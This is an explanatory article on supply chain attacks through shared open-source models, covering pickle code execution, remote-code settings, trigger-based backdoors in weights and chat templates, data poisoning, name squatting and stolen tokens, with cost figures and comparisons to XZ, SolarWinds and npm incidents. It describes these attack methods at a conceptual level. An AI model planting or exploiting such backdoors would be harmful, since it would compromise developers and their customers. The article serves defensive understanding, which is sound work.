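# Supply chain attacks on machine learning through shared open-source models

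## What a shared model contains and how it can be attacked

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through a component that they get from someone else. In machine learning, that component is often a pre-trained model, which users run or adapt instead of training their own. Training a capable model is expensive, so most teams start with one from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download trained models. An attacker who uploads a harmful model to a hub, or alters a sound one there, may be able to run programs on the computers of people who download it, or change how their products behave. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) referred to a "model supply chain" years before today's chatbots.

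The largest hub is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name. It had around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), who consider it impractical to review uploads by hand at that volume. By late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960, about 50% more. When the chip company Nvidia announced in September that it was buying the platform, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the platform had more than 18 million users and over 200,000 companies (Associated Press, *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face*, 2026).

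### One download, step by step

Suppose a small company wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. One of its developers finds a suitable language model on Hugging Face and starts by reading its documentation, called a model card. The publisher writes this card, which describes the model's purpose, test results and limitations. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it.

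The developer then downloads the model repository, the folder that holds all of the model's files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories as version-controlled, which means that the hub keeps earlier versions of the folder and the publisher can upload new files under the same name. Unless the developer's program specifies a version, it downloads the newest one.

Most of the download is weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The download also includes a short settings file that gives the type of network, the number of layers and their sizes. The developer loads the model with a software library, in this case Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. The library reads the settings, builds an empty network of the right shape and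 fills in the weights.

This works as long as the library already has the code for that type of network, which it doesn't for some models. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of researchers who invent a new way of encoding word positions and have to publish Python code along with the weights, because otherwise every user would have to write that code themselves. So some repositories contain Python files, and Transformers should run them only if the developer has turned on a setting named "trust_remote_code".

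With the setting on, the library downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with the same rights as any other Python program on the machine. The files can define a network layer, but they can also read saved passwords or connect to another computer, and the setting cannot allow one and block the other. A request to turn it on is not suspicious in itself, since even the repository of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese language model, contains such a file. Siddiq and colleagues use that file as their example.

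The chat template is first used when the developer types a question. A language model only continues a string of text, so the template turns the conversation into one long string, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, even two models with the same parent can use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The template therefore has to be distributed with the model. It is also a small program, with conditions and loops, that runs every time anyone uses the model. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), users generally take it for mere formatting.

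The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small dataset for a particular task. The dataset might be a few thousand of the company's old customer conversations, which the developer first passes through the same template. Fine-tuning produces new weights, but it starts from the downloaded ones, and anything the training didn't change remains. Finally, the company puts the model behind a chat window on its website, where customers use it without knowing about the repository or its publisher.

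### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

In a pickle file, a model's weights are part of a program. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and it became the standard for weights because it is convenient and can save nearly anything. Python objects are often more than blocks of numbers, and restoring one may require calling the function that constructs it. A pickle file therefore consists of instructions that Python carries out in order when it opens the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments from the file. The format places almost no limit on which function this can be, so a file that loads weights can also start a program on the user's computer.

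Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless demonstration that takes a pickle file containing a line of text and adds a call that prints a message. When Python loads the file, it prints the message and then returns the original text intact. Leaving the contents intact helps an attacker because the victim can still get a working model.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011. Even so, in March 2025 it found pickle files in about 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the main library for building models, has by default blocked calls to functions outside a short approved list. Users can extend the list, and some other libraries turn the restriction off because their models would not load otherwise.

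The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, has no place for executable instructions. According to its description on docs.rs, a software documentation site, a file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. This guarantee does not cover other files in the repository, which may include Python code. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model to safetensors also often leave the old pickle copy next to it. A safetensors file can itself contain weights that make the model behave harmfully when it runs.

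GGUF, introduced in 2023, is a format for running language models on one's own computer. Hugging Face's *GGUF* page describes it as a single file that holds both the weights and the metadata. It can store the weights at reduced precision to save memory, and it also contains the chat template. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. They also note that the companies that train large models typically release the full-precision weights and leave other members of the community to make the GGUF versions. A user who downloads one of these versions is therefore trusting whoever converted it as well as the original developer.

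### Routes of attack

**Malicious code.** An attacker can put harmful code into a pickle file or into the Python files that "trust_remote_code" allows to run. The attacker can also write documentation that tells the reader to install something or run a script. The direct victims are the people who load the model, and the harm begins as soon as they load it. The code can do anything the developer's account can do, which often includes reading the keys to the company's servers, and the damage may then spread to customers. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

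The developer may notice nothing, since the model can still work as its card describes. An alert from security software or an unusual network connection might reveal the attack. Fine-tuning or deleting the model afterwards does not help, because the code has already run.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a model's weights, without hiding any code in the file. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the standard example, from Gu and colleagues, a network that recognises traffic signs reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a certain sticker is on it.

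Their definition shows why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. Call an honestly trained model F and the attacker's version G. The user accepts a model only if its accuracy on a set of test examples reaches some target, say 95%. The attacker needs G to reach that target and also to give a different answer from F on every input that contains the trigger. G can do both as long as the trigger is absent from the test examples, and the attacker is free to choose a trigger that nobody would think to include. If a team fine-tunes G for a new task, the fine-tuned model must be accurate on that task and still give wrong answers when the trigger appears. This is harder to arrange, but Gu and colleagues did create a backdoor that survived retraining.

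The victims in this case are mostly the people who use or depend on the finished product. The harm may come months after the download, when the trigger appears, and the company will probably mistake it for an ordinary model error. Its severity depends on what the product lets the model do. In a chat window, the hidden behaviour may only produce a wrong answer, but if the model can send e-mail or change files, the same behaviour can cause it to take harmful actions.

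An altered chat template can produce much the same effect without any change to the weights. Fogel and colleagues describe a template that adds hidden instructions to the model's input when a trigger phrase occurs and otherwise works exactly like the original. Comparing the weights with the developer's release would not reveal the change. Anyone who finds this kind of backdoor can remove it by replacing the template, which is easier than removing a backdoor from billions of weights.

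**False or stolen identity.** Harmful code and backdoors have no effect until someone downloads the model containing them, and the simplest way to get people to download it is to use a name they trust. In name squatting, the attacker publishes under a name that users will mistake for a known model or organisation. Siddiq and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which the attacker copies a sound model, adds harmful code and offers the copy as an improved version. A careful user could spot either attack by checking closely who published the model.

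That check fails if the attacker has taken over the real publisher's account. Programs log in to Hugging Face with access tokens, strings that work like passwords, and developers sometimes leave them in public code by accident. With a stolen token, an attacker can replace the files in a repository that thousands of people already use, while its name and download count stay the same. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one token may give access to many repositories. An attacker can also leave the original repository clean and tamper with the files on their way to the user, for instance on a company's internal copy of the hub.

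Both the harm from a false or stolen identity and its timing depend on what the attacker uses the identity to deliver. The developer whose name the attacker used is also a victim, and may learn of the attack only when complaints arrive.

### Malicious, vulnerable and poisoned models

A malicious model is one that somebody built or altered to do harm, whereas a vulnerable model contains a mistake that somebody else could exploit. Siddiq and colleagues mention authors who leave passwords in their published code or call other software in unsafe ways. A vulnerable model may run for years without hurting anyone, because it does harm only if someone finds and exploits the mistake.

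The software that loads models can be vulnerable too. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, described one in Transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. The library could download a stranger's Python file and save it to disk, though not run it, before checking whether the user had agreed to remote code. The firm Pluto Security disclosed another flaw in June 2026. *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, published by VPNCentral, reports that a specially made settings file in a malicious model could cause the library to download and run an attacker's code even if the developer had left "trust_remote_code" off, as advised.

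It is also hard to tell from a file whether its author meant harm. Pickle files normally contain function calls, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, which describes a tool that inspects uploads for dangerous code, states that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". A model that a scanner marks as unsafe or suspicious may therefore come from an attacker, a careless author or someone who did nothing wrong. Any count of "malicious models" depends on which of these cases it includes.

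Poisoned training data can also put a backdoor in a model. An attacker who trains a model can add doctored examples to the training set deliberately, as Gu and colleagues did. An honest developer may also collect such examples unknowingly, for instance from web pages that an attacker has edited, and then publish the resulting model in good faith, under the right name and in a safe format. For the user, the effect can be the same as that of deliberately altered weights. Checking that the files match the developer's release would not help, because the poisoning happened before release. The user would need the model's provenance, the record of where it came from, and in particular a trustworthy account of its training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues find that model cards are often vague about this data.

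## Cost and usage figures that explain why teams reuse models

A team that distrusts a publisher's description of a model could train its own, but training a capable language model costs so much more than adapting an existing one that few teams would choose to do it.

### The price of training and the price of fine-tuning

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters is the number of weights in the model and tokens is the number of words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per weight. The estimate is a little low because it leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating each token to earlier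 ones in a long text.

Under this rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23, operations. Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), and a common data-centre GPU might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, one GPU would need 500,000 hours, or 57 years, and a thousand working together would need about three weeks. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the bill is $1.25 million either way.

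If someone else has already paid to train the model, the team only has to fine-tune it. By the same rule, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^18 operations, or about 3.3 GPU-hours, and costs roughly $8. A few thousand customer conversations, like those in the earlier example, would probably total less than 100 million tokens.

The gap between training a model and adapting one existed before chatbots. In 2017 Gu and colleagues wrote that training an image-recognition network often took weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one could take a few hours on a single GPU. They also reported that two days before a major conference's deadline, Amazon's price for a machine with 16 GPUs hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. That is $9 an hour per GPU, so the $2.50 assumed above depends on demand.

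Real training runs cost more than the rule's estimate. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, reports 1.46 million GPU-hours. That is nearly three times the estimate, or $3.65 million at $2.50 an hour. Some of the difference probably comes from GPUs waiting for data or for each other, and some from restarts and later stages of training.

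This figure covers only the machines. Ten engineers who each cost $300,000 a year would add $1.5 million over six months. The team also has to collect, clean and perhaps license the data, and pay for experiments that fail before the final run. Larger models cost far more. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement on the programmer Willison's blog (2025).

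Fine-tuning a model costs more than the $8 of GPU time because it also takes people and data. If an engineer spends two weeks preparing the conversations, that costs around $12,000, which makes the GPU cost negligible. Training from scratch would still cost several hundred times as much. It would also require skills that many teams lack. When Meiklejohn and colleagues describe whom shared models serve, they mention a lack of expertise as well as a lack of computing power.

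### What people download

Hugging Face's logs provide the best record of how much models are reused. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. To keep automated downloads from dominating the data, they counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

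Those downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which produced 2,875 different models over the five years. These made up about 0.15% of the models on the hub but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The other half was spread over some 848,000 models, averaging roughly 1,300 downloads each.

The mix of publishers has also changed. Before late 2022, the top 100 developers accounted for over 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone for 40–60%. Among the most downloaded models, the share from companies fell from 69% in the period to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share from individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, took 14% of recent downloads.

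Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Converters, whom GGUF users have to trust, are therefore a normal part of the supply chain. Longpre and colleagues report that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, which makes the provenance of popular models harder to examine.

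Many models on the hub are derived from other models there. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 of them copies with the weights stored at reduced precision. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but through them the family grew to 147 models over five generations, and a user of a model in the last generation depends on every publisher before it in the chain.

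About a third of the models had no model card, and half of the existing cards were shorter than about 240 words. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to become shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also tend to become more permissive, sometimes against the terms of the original model. The trees are based on what publishers enter in their repositories, so a descendant is missing from its tree if its publisher leaves out the parent.

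Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small, outdated Meta model whenever its developers' automatic tests run, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. An attacker can also inflate a count on purpose. Counts can understate use too, because a company may download a model once and then run it on hundreds of machines. The researchers recommend their data for broad trends and relative popularity more than for exact shares.

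The figures also don't show why people download models. Some of the demand is for large models that users could never afford to train, as one would expect if cost were the reason. The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025. But the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads were of quite small models. By the rule above, training a model of 406 million parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $4,200, which many companies could pay. If they download such models anyway, the price of GPU time can hardly be the main reason. It seems more likely that they lack the data or the staff, or see no point in repeating finished work.

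### Three companies and a congressional inquiry

Asking companies why they reuse models gives more direct evidence of their motives. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies were Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report followed a seven-month investigation and made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

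Airbnb put models from Alibaba into its customer support. Anysphere built its own programming model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, much as the small company fine-tuned its assistant, but at a larger scale. DoorDash divided the work of an internal code review system, as IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* describes, giving harder tasks to a leading American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said the combination performed better than its previous system and cost less.

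Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column on the report, that all three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open ones. According to the report, cost is a major part of the appeal, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers pay to use them online.

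Unlike the $1.25 million above, this figure compares two models that somebody else trained and runs. It may explain why a company prefers a Chinese model to an American one, but not why it avoids training from scratch, which it probably never considered for a task like routine code review. A company that rents a model over the internet never opens the model's files, so it avoids some of the attacks that a download makes possible. The report did not estimate what it costs companies to run open models on their own machines, which is the most relevant figure for downloads.

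It is uncertain how widespread the practice is. The report cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairs warn that this may greatly understate the true level, because OpenRouter does not record the use of models on private machines. But Longpre and colleagues had already considered OpenRouter as a data source and rejected it, because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures lean towards models that are not available elsewhere as paid services. It is not known whether these biases are larger than any undercount from private machines.

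The companies' answers also call for caution, because all three were facing questions from politicians worried about Chinese technology and had good reason to cite respectable commercial motives and describe careful checks. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, and Uren finds their report "a bit handwavy" on the security risks. Still, the chairs accept that companies use Chinese models for their cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models, and they had no interest in making those models look attractive. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing the models out because of geopolitical risk, which suggests that a low price may not be enough to keep companies using them.

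### How much checking is worth paying for

Reusing a model is cheaper than training one as long as p × L is smaller than S, where p is the chance that the downloaded model is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and S is the training cost that reuse saves.

If reusing a model saves the $1.25 million from the example and a harmful model would cause a $10 million loss, training from scratch makes sense only if the chance of a harmful model exceeds 12.5%. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $10,000, less than 1% of the saving. These chances and losses are hypothetical, and no company knows its real ones. Training from scratch would still leave some risk, since a team that gathers its text from the web can pick up poisoned examples. A company would therefore have little reason to give up reuse altogether, and its practical decision is how much to spend on checking models.

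A company saves money by reviewing a model if the review costs less than the average loss it prevents. Suppose a thorough review costs $5,000 and catches half of all harmful models, each of which would otherwise cost the company $10 million. If one model in a thousand is harmful, the review prevents an average loss of $5,000 and breaks even. If only one in ten thousand is harmful, the review prevents an average loss of $500, and a company that considers only its own finances will skip it.

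If a thousand companies use the same model and face the same odds, one published review would be worth $500 to each of them and $500,000 in total. That is a hundred times its price, but no company has a reason to pay for it alone, and each does best if another pays. Economists call this free-riding, and it gets worse if users take a high download count as a sign that someone has already checked the model. A company may also leave part of the loss out of its estimate, because its customers bear some of the harm when a backdoor gives them a wrong answer.

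Model reuse also gives attackers an incentive, because one upload can reach everyone who downloads the model. The reward for the same work grows with the model's popularity, and models derived from it add to that reward if the harmful part survives fine-tuning or conversion.

The concentration of downloads in a small share of models helps defenders somewhat. At $5,000 each, reviewing the 2,875 models that make up half of all downloads would cost about $14 million, which a hub or a group of large companies could afford. Reviewing the other 848,000 would cost over $4 billion, and each review would benefit far fewer users. Publishers can also replace files under the same name, so each model would need another review whenever it changed.

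Quick, inexpensive checks are worthwhile even for a single user. DoorDash told the committees that it allows only secure file formats and compares model files with cryptographic hashes, as Uren reports. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The comparison takes minutes and reveals tampering if the company has a trustworthy hash to compare with, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there when the publisher computed the original hash. DoorDash also said that it treats model output as untrusted, which limits the damage from a harmful model even if nobody knows it is harmful. Some teams skip even the quick checks, since models that scanners had flagged have turned up in users' published code.

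### Whether cheaper training will end reuse

The cost argument for reusing models depends on the price of training, which is falling fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and relates that score to the training computation, F, by the formula C = k log F + b, where k is how much capability increases with log F and b is the quality of the algorithms.

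The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each using one training method at several sizes. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so a given capability needs about one-sixth as much computation as it did a year earlier. But k is uncertain because it comes from three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the yearly reduction could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 50.

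GPUs also become cheaper for the work they do, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This work uses an older estimate of 3 for the algorithms. Applied to the example, and assuming that the rates continue, these figures give the following cost of training a model with the capability that $1.25 million buys today:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After one year | After two years | After three years |
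|---|---|---|---|
| None | $960,000 | $740,000 | $570,000 |
| 3 times | $320,000 | $82,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 times | $160,000 | $21,000 | $2,600 |

If the bottom row is right, a small company could afford to train its own equivalent of today's model in three years, but by then it would probably no longer want one. By the same estimates, the capability of the leading models rises by 0.55 points a year, while better algorithms add only about 0.3 points a year to a model trained with a fixed amount of computation, so a team that used the same amount of computation every year would fall steadily further behind. To keep up, it would need about 4.5 times more computation each year, and its bill would grow roughly 3.5-fold a year even with cheaper GPUs. A team that downloads a model avoids this bill because the publisher pays for the training.

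More recent evidence strengthens the objection. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Outsiders had generally assumed that these models took more computation, so even some of the best models cost less to train than most people thought.

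Training is still expensive. At the rates in the example, 10^26 operations would cost about $174 million, and a model that needed a tenth as many would cost about $17 million. McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research and development. IT之家 reports that he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also says that laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. A team without access to the most efficient methods cannot train a model as cheaply, but it can download one from a publisher that has them.

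The objection is stronger for tasks whose demands stay the same. A shop that sorts product photographs into 50 categories does not need a more capable model every year. Training a model of median size would cost $4,200, which is already less than the $5,000 review in the example above. That cost would fall to about $1,080 within a year if algorithms improve threefold, and to about $540 if they improve sixfold. For such a task, a team with the right data and staff might spend less on training a model than on thoroughly checking a stranger's.

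## Comparison with attacks on open-source packages

Companies were using code written by strangers long before they used shared models. Programmers build most software partly from open-source packages, which are pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Attackers have often put harmful code into these packages, so companies have developed habits such as reading what has changed in a new version before installing it. How well those habits protect someone who downloads a model depends on how similar the two supply chains are.

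Meiklejohn and colleagues match the software and machine learning supply chains stage by stage. In software, programmers write source code. A build process combines it with other people's packages, called its dependencies, and produces a finished package, which a registry distributes. In machine learning, the training code corresponds to the source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the finished package. The training data corresponds "roughly" to a subset of the dependencies, which also include the libraries that run the training and any pre-trained model it starts from. At a conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues drew both chains with the same eight points of attack and changed little more than the labels, from "build" to "train" and from "package" to "model".

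### Software attacks at each stage

In March 2024 a software developer found hidden code in the source of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in many Linux systems. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the code probably gave outsiders a way into servers through the remote login program. Someone with permission to change the project's files had added most of it, disguised as compressed test data. Freund thought this person was more likely to have taken part in the attack than to have been hacked. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is a change to the code that defines or trains the network. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research on backdoors that come entirely from the network's structure, without changes to the weights.

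An attack through a dependency hit LiteLLM, a Python package that passes a program's requests to language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, PyPI offered two malicious LiteLLM versions for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the probable origin as Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy, apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. These versions searched users' machines for passwords and keys. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

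A team that trains a model depends on ordinary software just as a programmer does, and Meiklejohn and colleagues list several attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow. Unlike a programmer, the team also depends on training text and parent models. Poisoned text or a backdoor in a parent model can do harm even if every library is secure.

In 2020, attackers compromised the build process of SolarWinds, a company that sells network monitoring software. Its Orion product was commercial, but the method would work equally well on an open-source project. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program that the attackers installed on the build server. Every second, the program checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update (Krebs on Security,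 2021).

Nearly 18,000 customers received that update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by GAO, the US government's audit office. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 of them, as reported in The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The maker of a backdoored model could use a trigger to be just as selective, so a download count would be a poor guide to the number of victims. Meiklejohn and colleagues know of at least one real case at the training stage itself, in which the Chinese company ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run.

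Attackers can also use a stolen login to publish malicious code without tampering with the source or the build. In September 2025, attackers lured an npm developer to a fake login page and used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages. Together, these packages were downloaded over two billion times a week, according to Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025).

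About a week later, a self-spreading program known as Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that it infected over 500 packages. The program searched a developer's machine for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer and published infected versions of their other packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could then spread the infection further.

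### Stolen tokens and abandoned names

Attacks on logins and names work almost the same way on a model hub as on a package registry, because logins and names serve the same purpose on both. In November 2023 the security firm Lasso searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed Hugging Face tokens and found 1,681 that still worked, SecurityWeek reported. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The tokens of 655 users allowed changes to files, in 77 cases to an organisation's files. Lasso's count does not show that anyone used these tokens in an attack.

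A self-spreading attack like Shai-Hulud is possible among models in principle, because a pickle file can run code on a developer's machine, which may hold a token for the developer's own repositories. It would probably spread more slowly than it did through npm, because loading a model usually downloads only one repository. Installing an npm package automatically installs everything the package depends on, and many companies' build systems do this all day.

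Name squatting needs even less adaptation. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe models that pose as Llama or as the work of a reputable organisation. These exploit the same inattention as a package with a misspelled name. Name squatting can also fool automated systems. In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time, and Help Net Security reports that the build records named "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source instead of the real project, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

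An attacker may not need a lookalike name if the real one is available. Programs request a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the publisher's name and the model's. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the publisher's name and upload a different model under the old full name. Programs that still contained that name would then download the new model's files.

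Users have some chance of noticing if the publisher deletes everything, because their programs stop working until somebody takes over the name. They are less likely to notice if the publisher first transfers the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users' programs run without interruption throughout.

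Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still offered models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered one abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the machine running it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited permissions. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names open to re-registration. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. The experiments don't establish whether criminals had used the attack.

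Harm can also reach people who never chose the affected component. A Vertex AI customer could have received the replaced model without visiting Hugging Face. LiteLLM warned that some people had installed its malicious versions only because another package, such as a framework for AI agents, required LiteLLM. Harm in a parent model can likewise spread to the models derived from it, as it could in a family like Granite.

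### What weights lack

The comparison is weakest for source code. A reviewer who reads and understands all of a program's source can find a hidden function, because the source determines what the program does. Training code determines very little about a model's behaviour, which depends mostly on the training data, a dependency in the mapping. The same code can produce a polite assistant from one collection of text and an abusive one from another, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code in either case.

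Publishers often keep this data to themselves, and releasing it would only partly solve the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example learned from 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read them, assuming three words for every four tokens. Software can search the text for known phrases, but examples that each look harmless to a reader may together teach the model something harmful.

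**Comparing versions.** Programmers usually check a new version of a package with a tool that lists the changed lines, rather than rereading the whole package. Freund found one part of the XZ backdoor in a line that was in the release archives but not in the project's public source. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier PyPI packages and 20 container images (which bundle a program with everything it needs to run) with the source code it had built them from. All 40 matched.

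A computer can compare two sets of weights just as easily, but a reader can learn little from the result beyond whether anything changed. Ordinary fine-tuning may change one weight from 0.0132 to 0.0131 and make similar changes to billions of others. A correction that makes the model safer looks much like an alteration that adds a backdoor. The settings, chat template and Python files in a repository are text, so people can still compare them line by line.

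The XZ backdoor shows how useful unreadable files are to an attacker. Most of it was in compressed data files that reviewers had no practical way of reading, and the project had a plausible reason to contain them. Model weights are also unreadable, and everyone expects a model to come with many gigabytes of them. Freund started to investigate XZ partly because logins that normally took 0.3 seconds were taking 0.8. A backdoor in weights would not cause such a delay, because altered weights in a network of the same shape require the same calculations as before.

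**Repeating the training.** A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file from the same source, so an outsider can build the package on a clean machine and compare it with the official release. This check would expose tampering like that at SolarWinds, but many software projects don't have reproducible builds either.

The check is rarely practical for a large model. The outsider would need the training data and a lot of computing power, such as the 1.46 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 8B. Even then the weights might differ, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculation. In a common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary from run to run. Developers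 can enforce a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and a different type of GPU may still give a different result. Small differences accumulate over a long training run, and an outsider who finds that the weights differ cannot tell from the weights alone whether anyone tampered with the model.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to prove that a model came from a particular training run. In one approach, the developer gives a verifier a record of the training, but Meiklejohn and colleagues note that this means handing over the entire dataset. Other methods keep the data secret, but none yet works for large models with proofs of reasonable size and computing time. Even a successful proof would not show that the data was harmless.

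**Repairing descendants.** Suppose a team fine-tunes a parent model with weights P, adding changes D, so that the team's model has weights P + D. If the publisher later discovers a backdoor in P and releases corrected weights P′, the team's model is still P + D and keeps any part of the backdoor that survived fine-tuning.

The team could calculate P′ + D, but its fine-tuning produced D as an adjustment to P, so the team would have to test whether D suits P′. Repeating the fine-tuning from P′ would be safer, and it can be cheap if the team has kept its data, since the GPU time in the earlier example cost only $8. But the team first has to hear about the problem, and a publisher cannot notify people whose models it doesn't know about. In a family of several generations, each publisher also has to wait for the one before it.

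Software is easier to repair, since its owner can usually install the corrected package and rebuild without rewriting anything. But a container image that includes a malicious package will keep it until someone rebuilds the image. For a variant of the npm worm that affected more than 400 packages, Microsoft tells companies to rebuild both the affected systems and the software made on them.

### Thompson's compiler

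Readable source code offers less protection than it may seem to. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiler to produce the next one.

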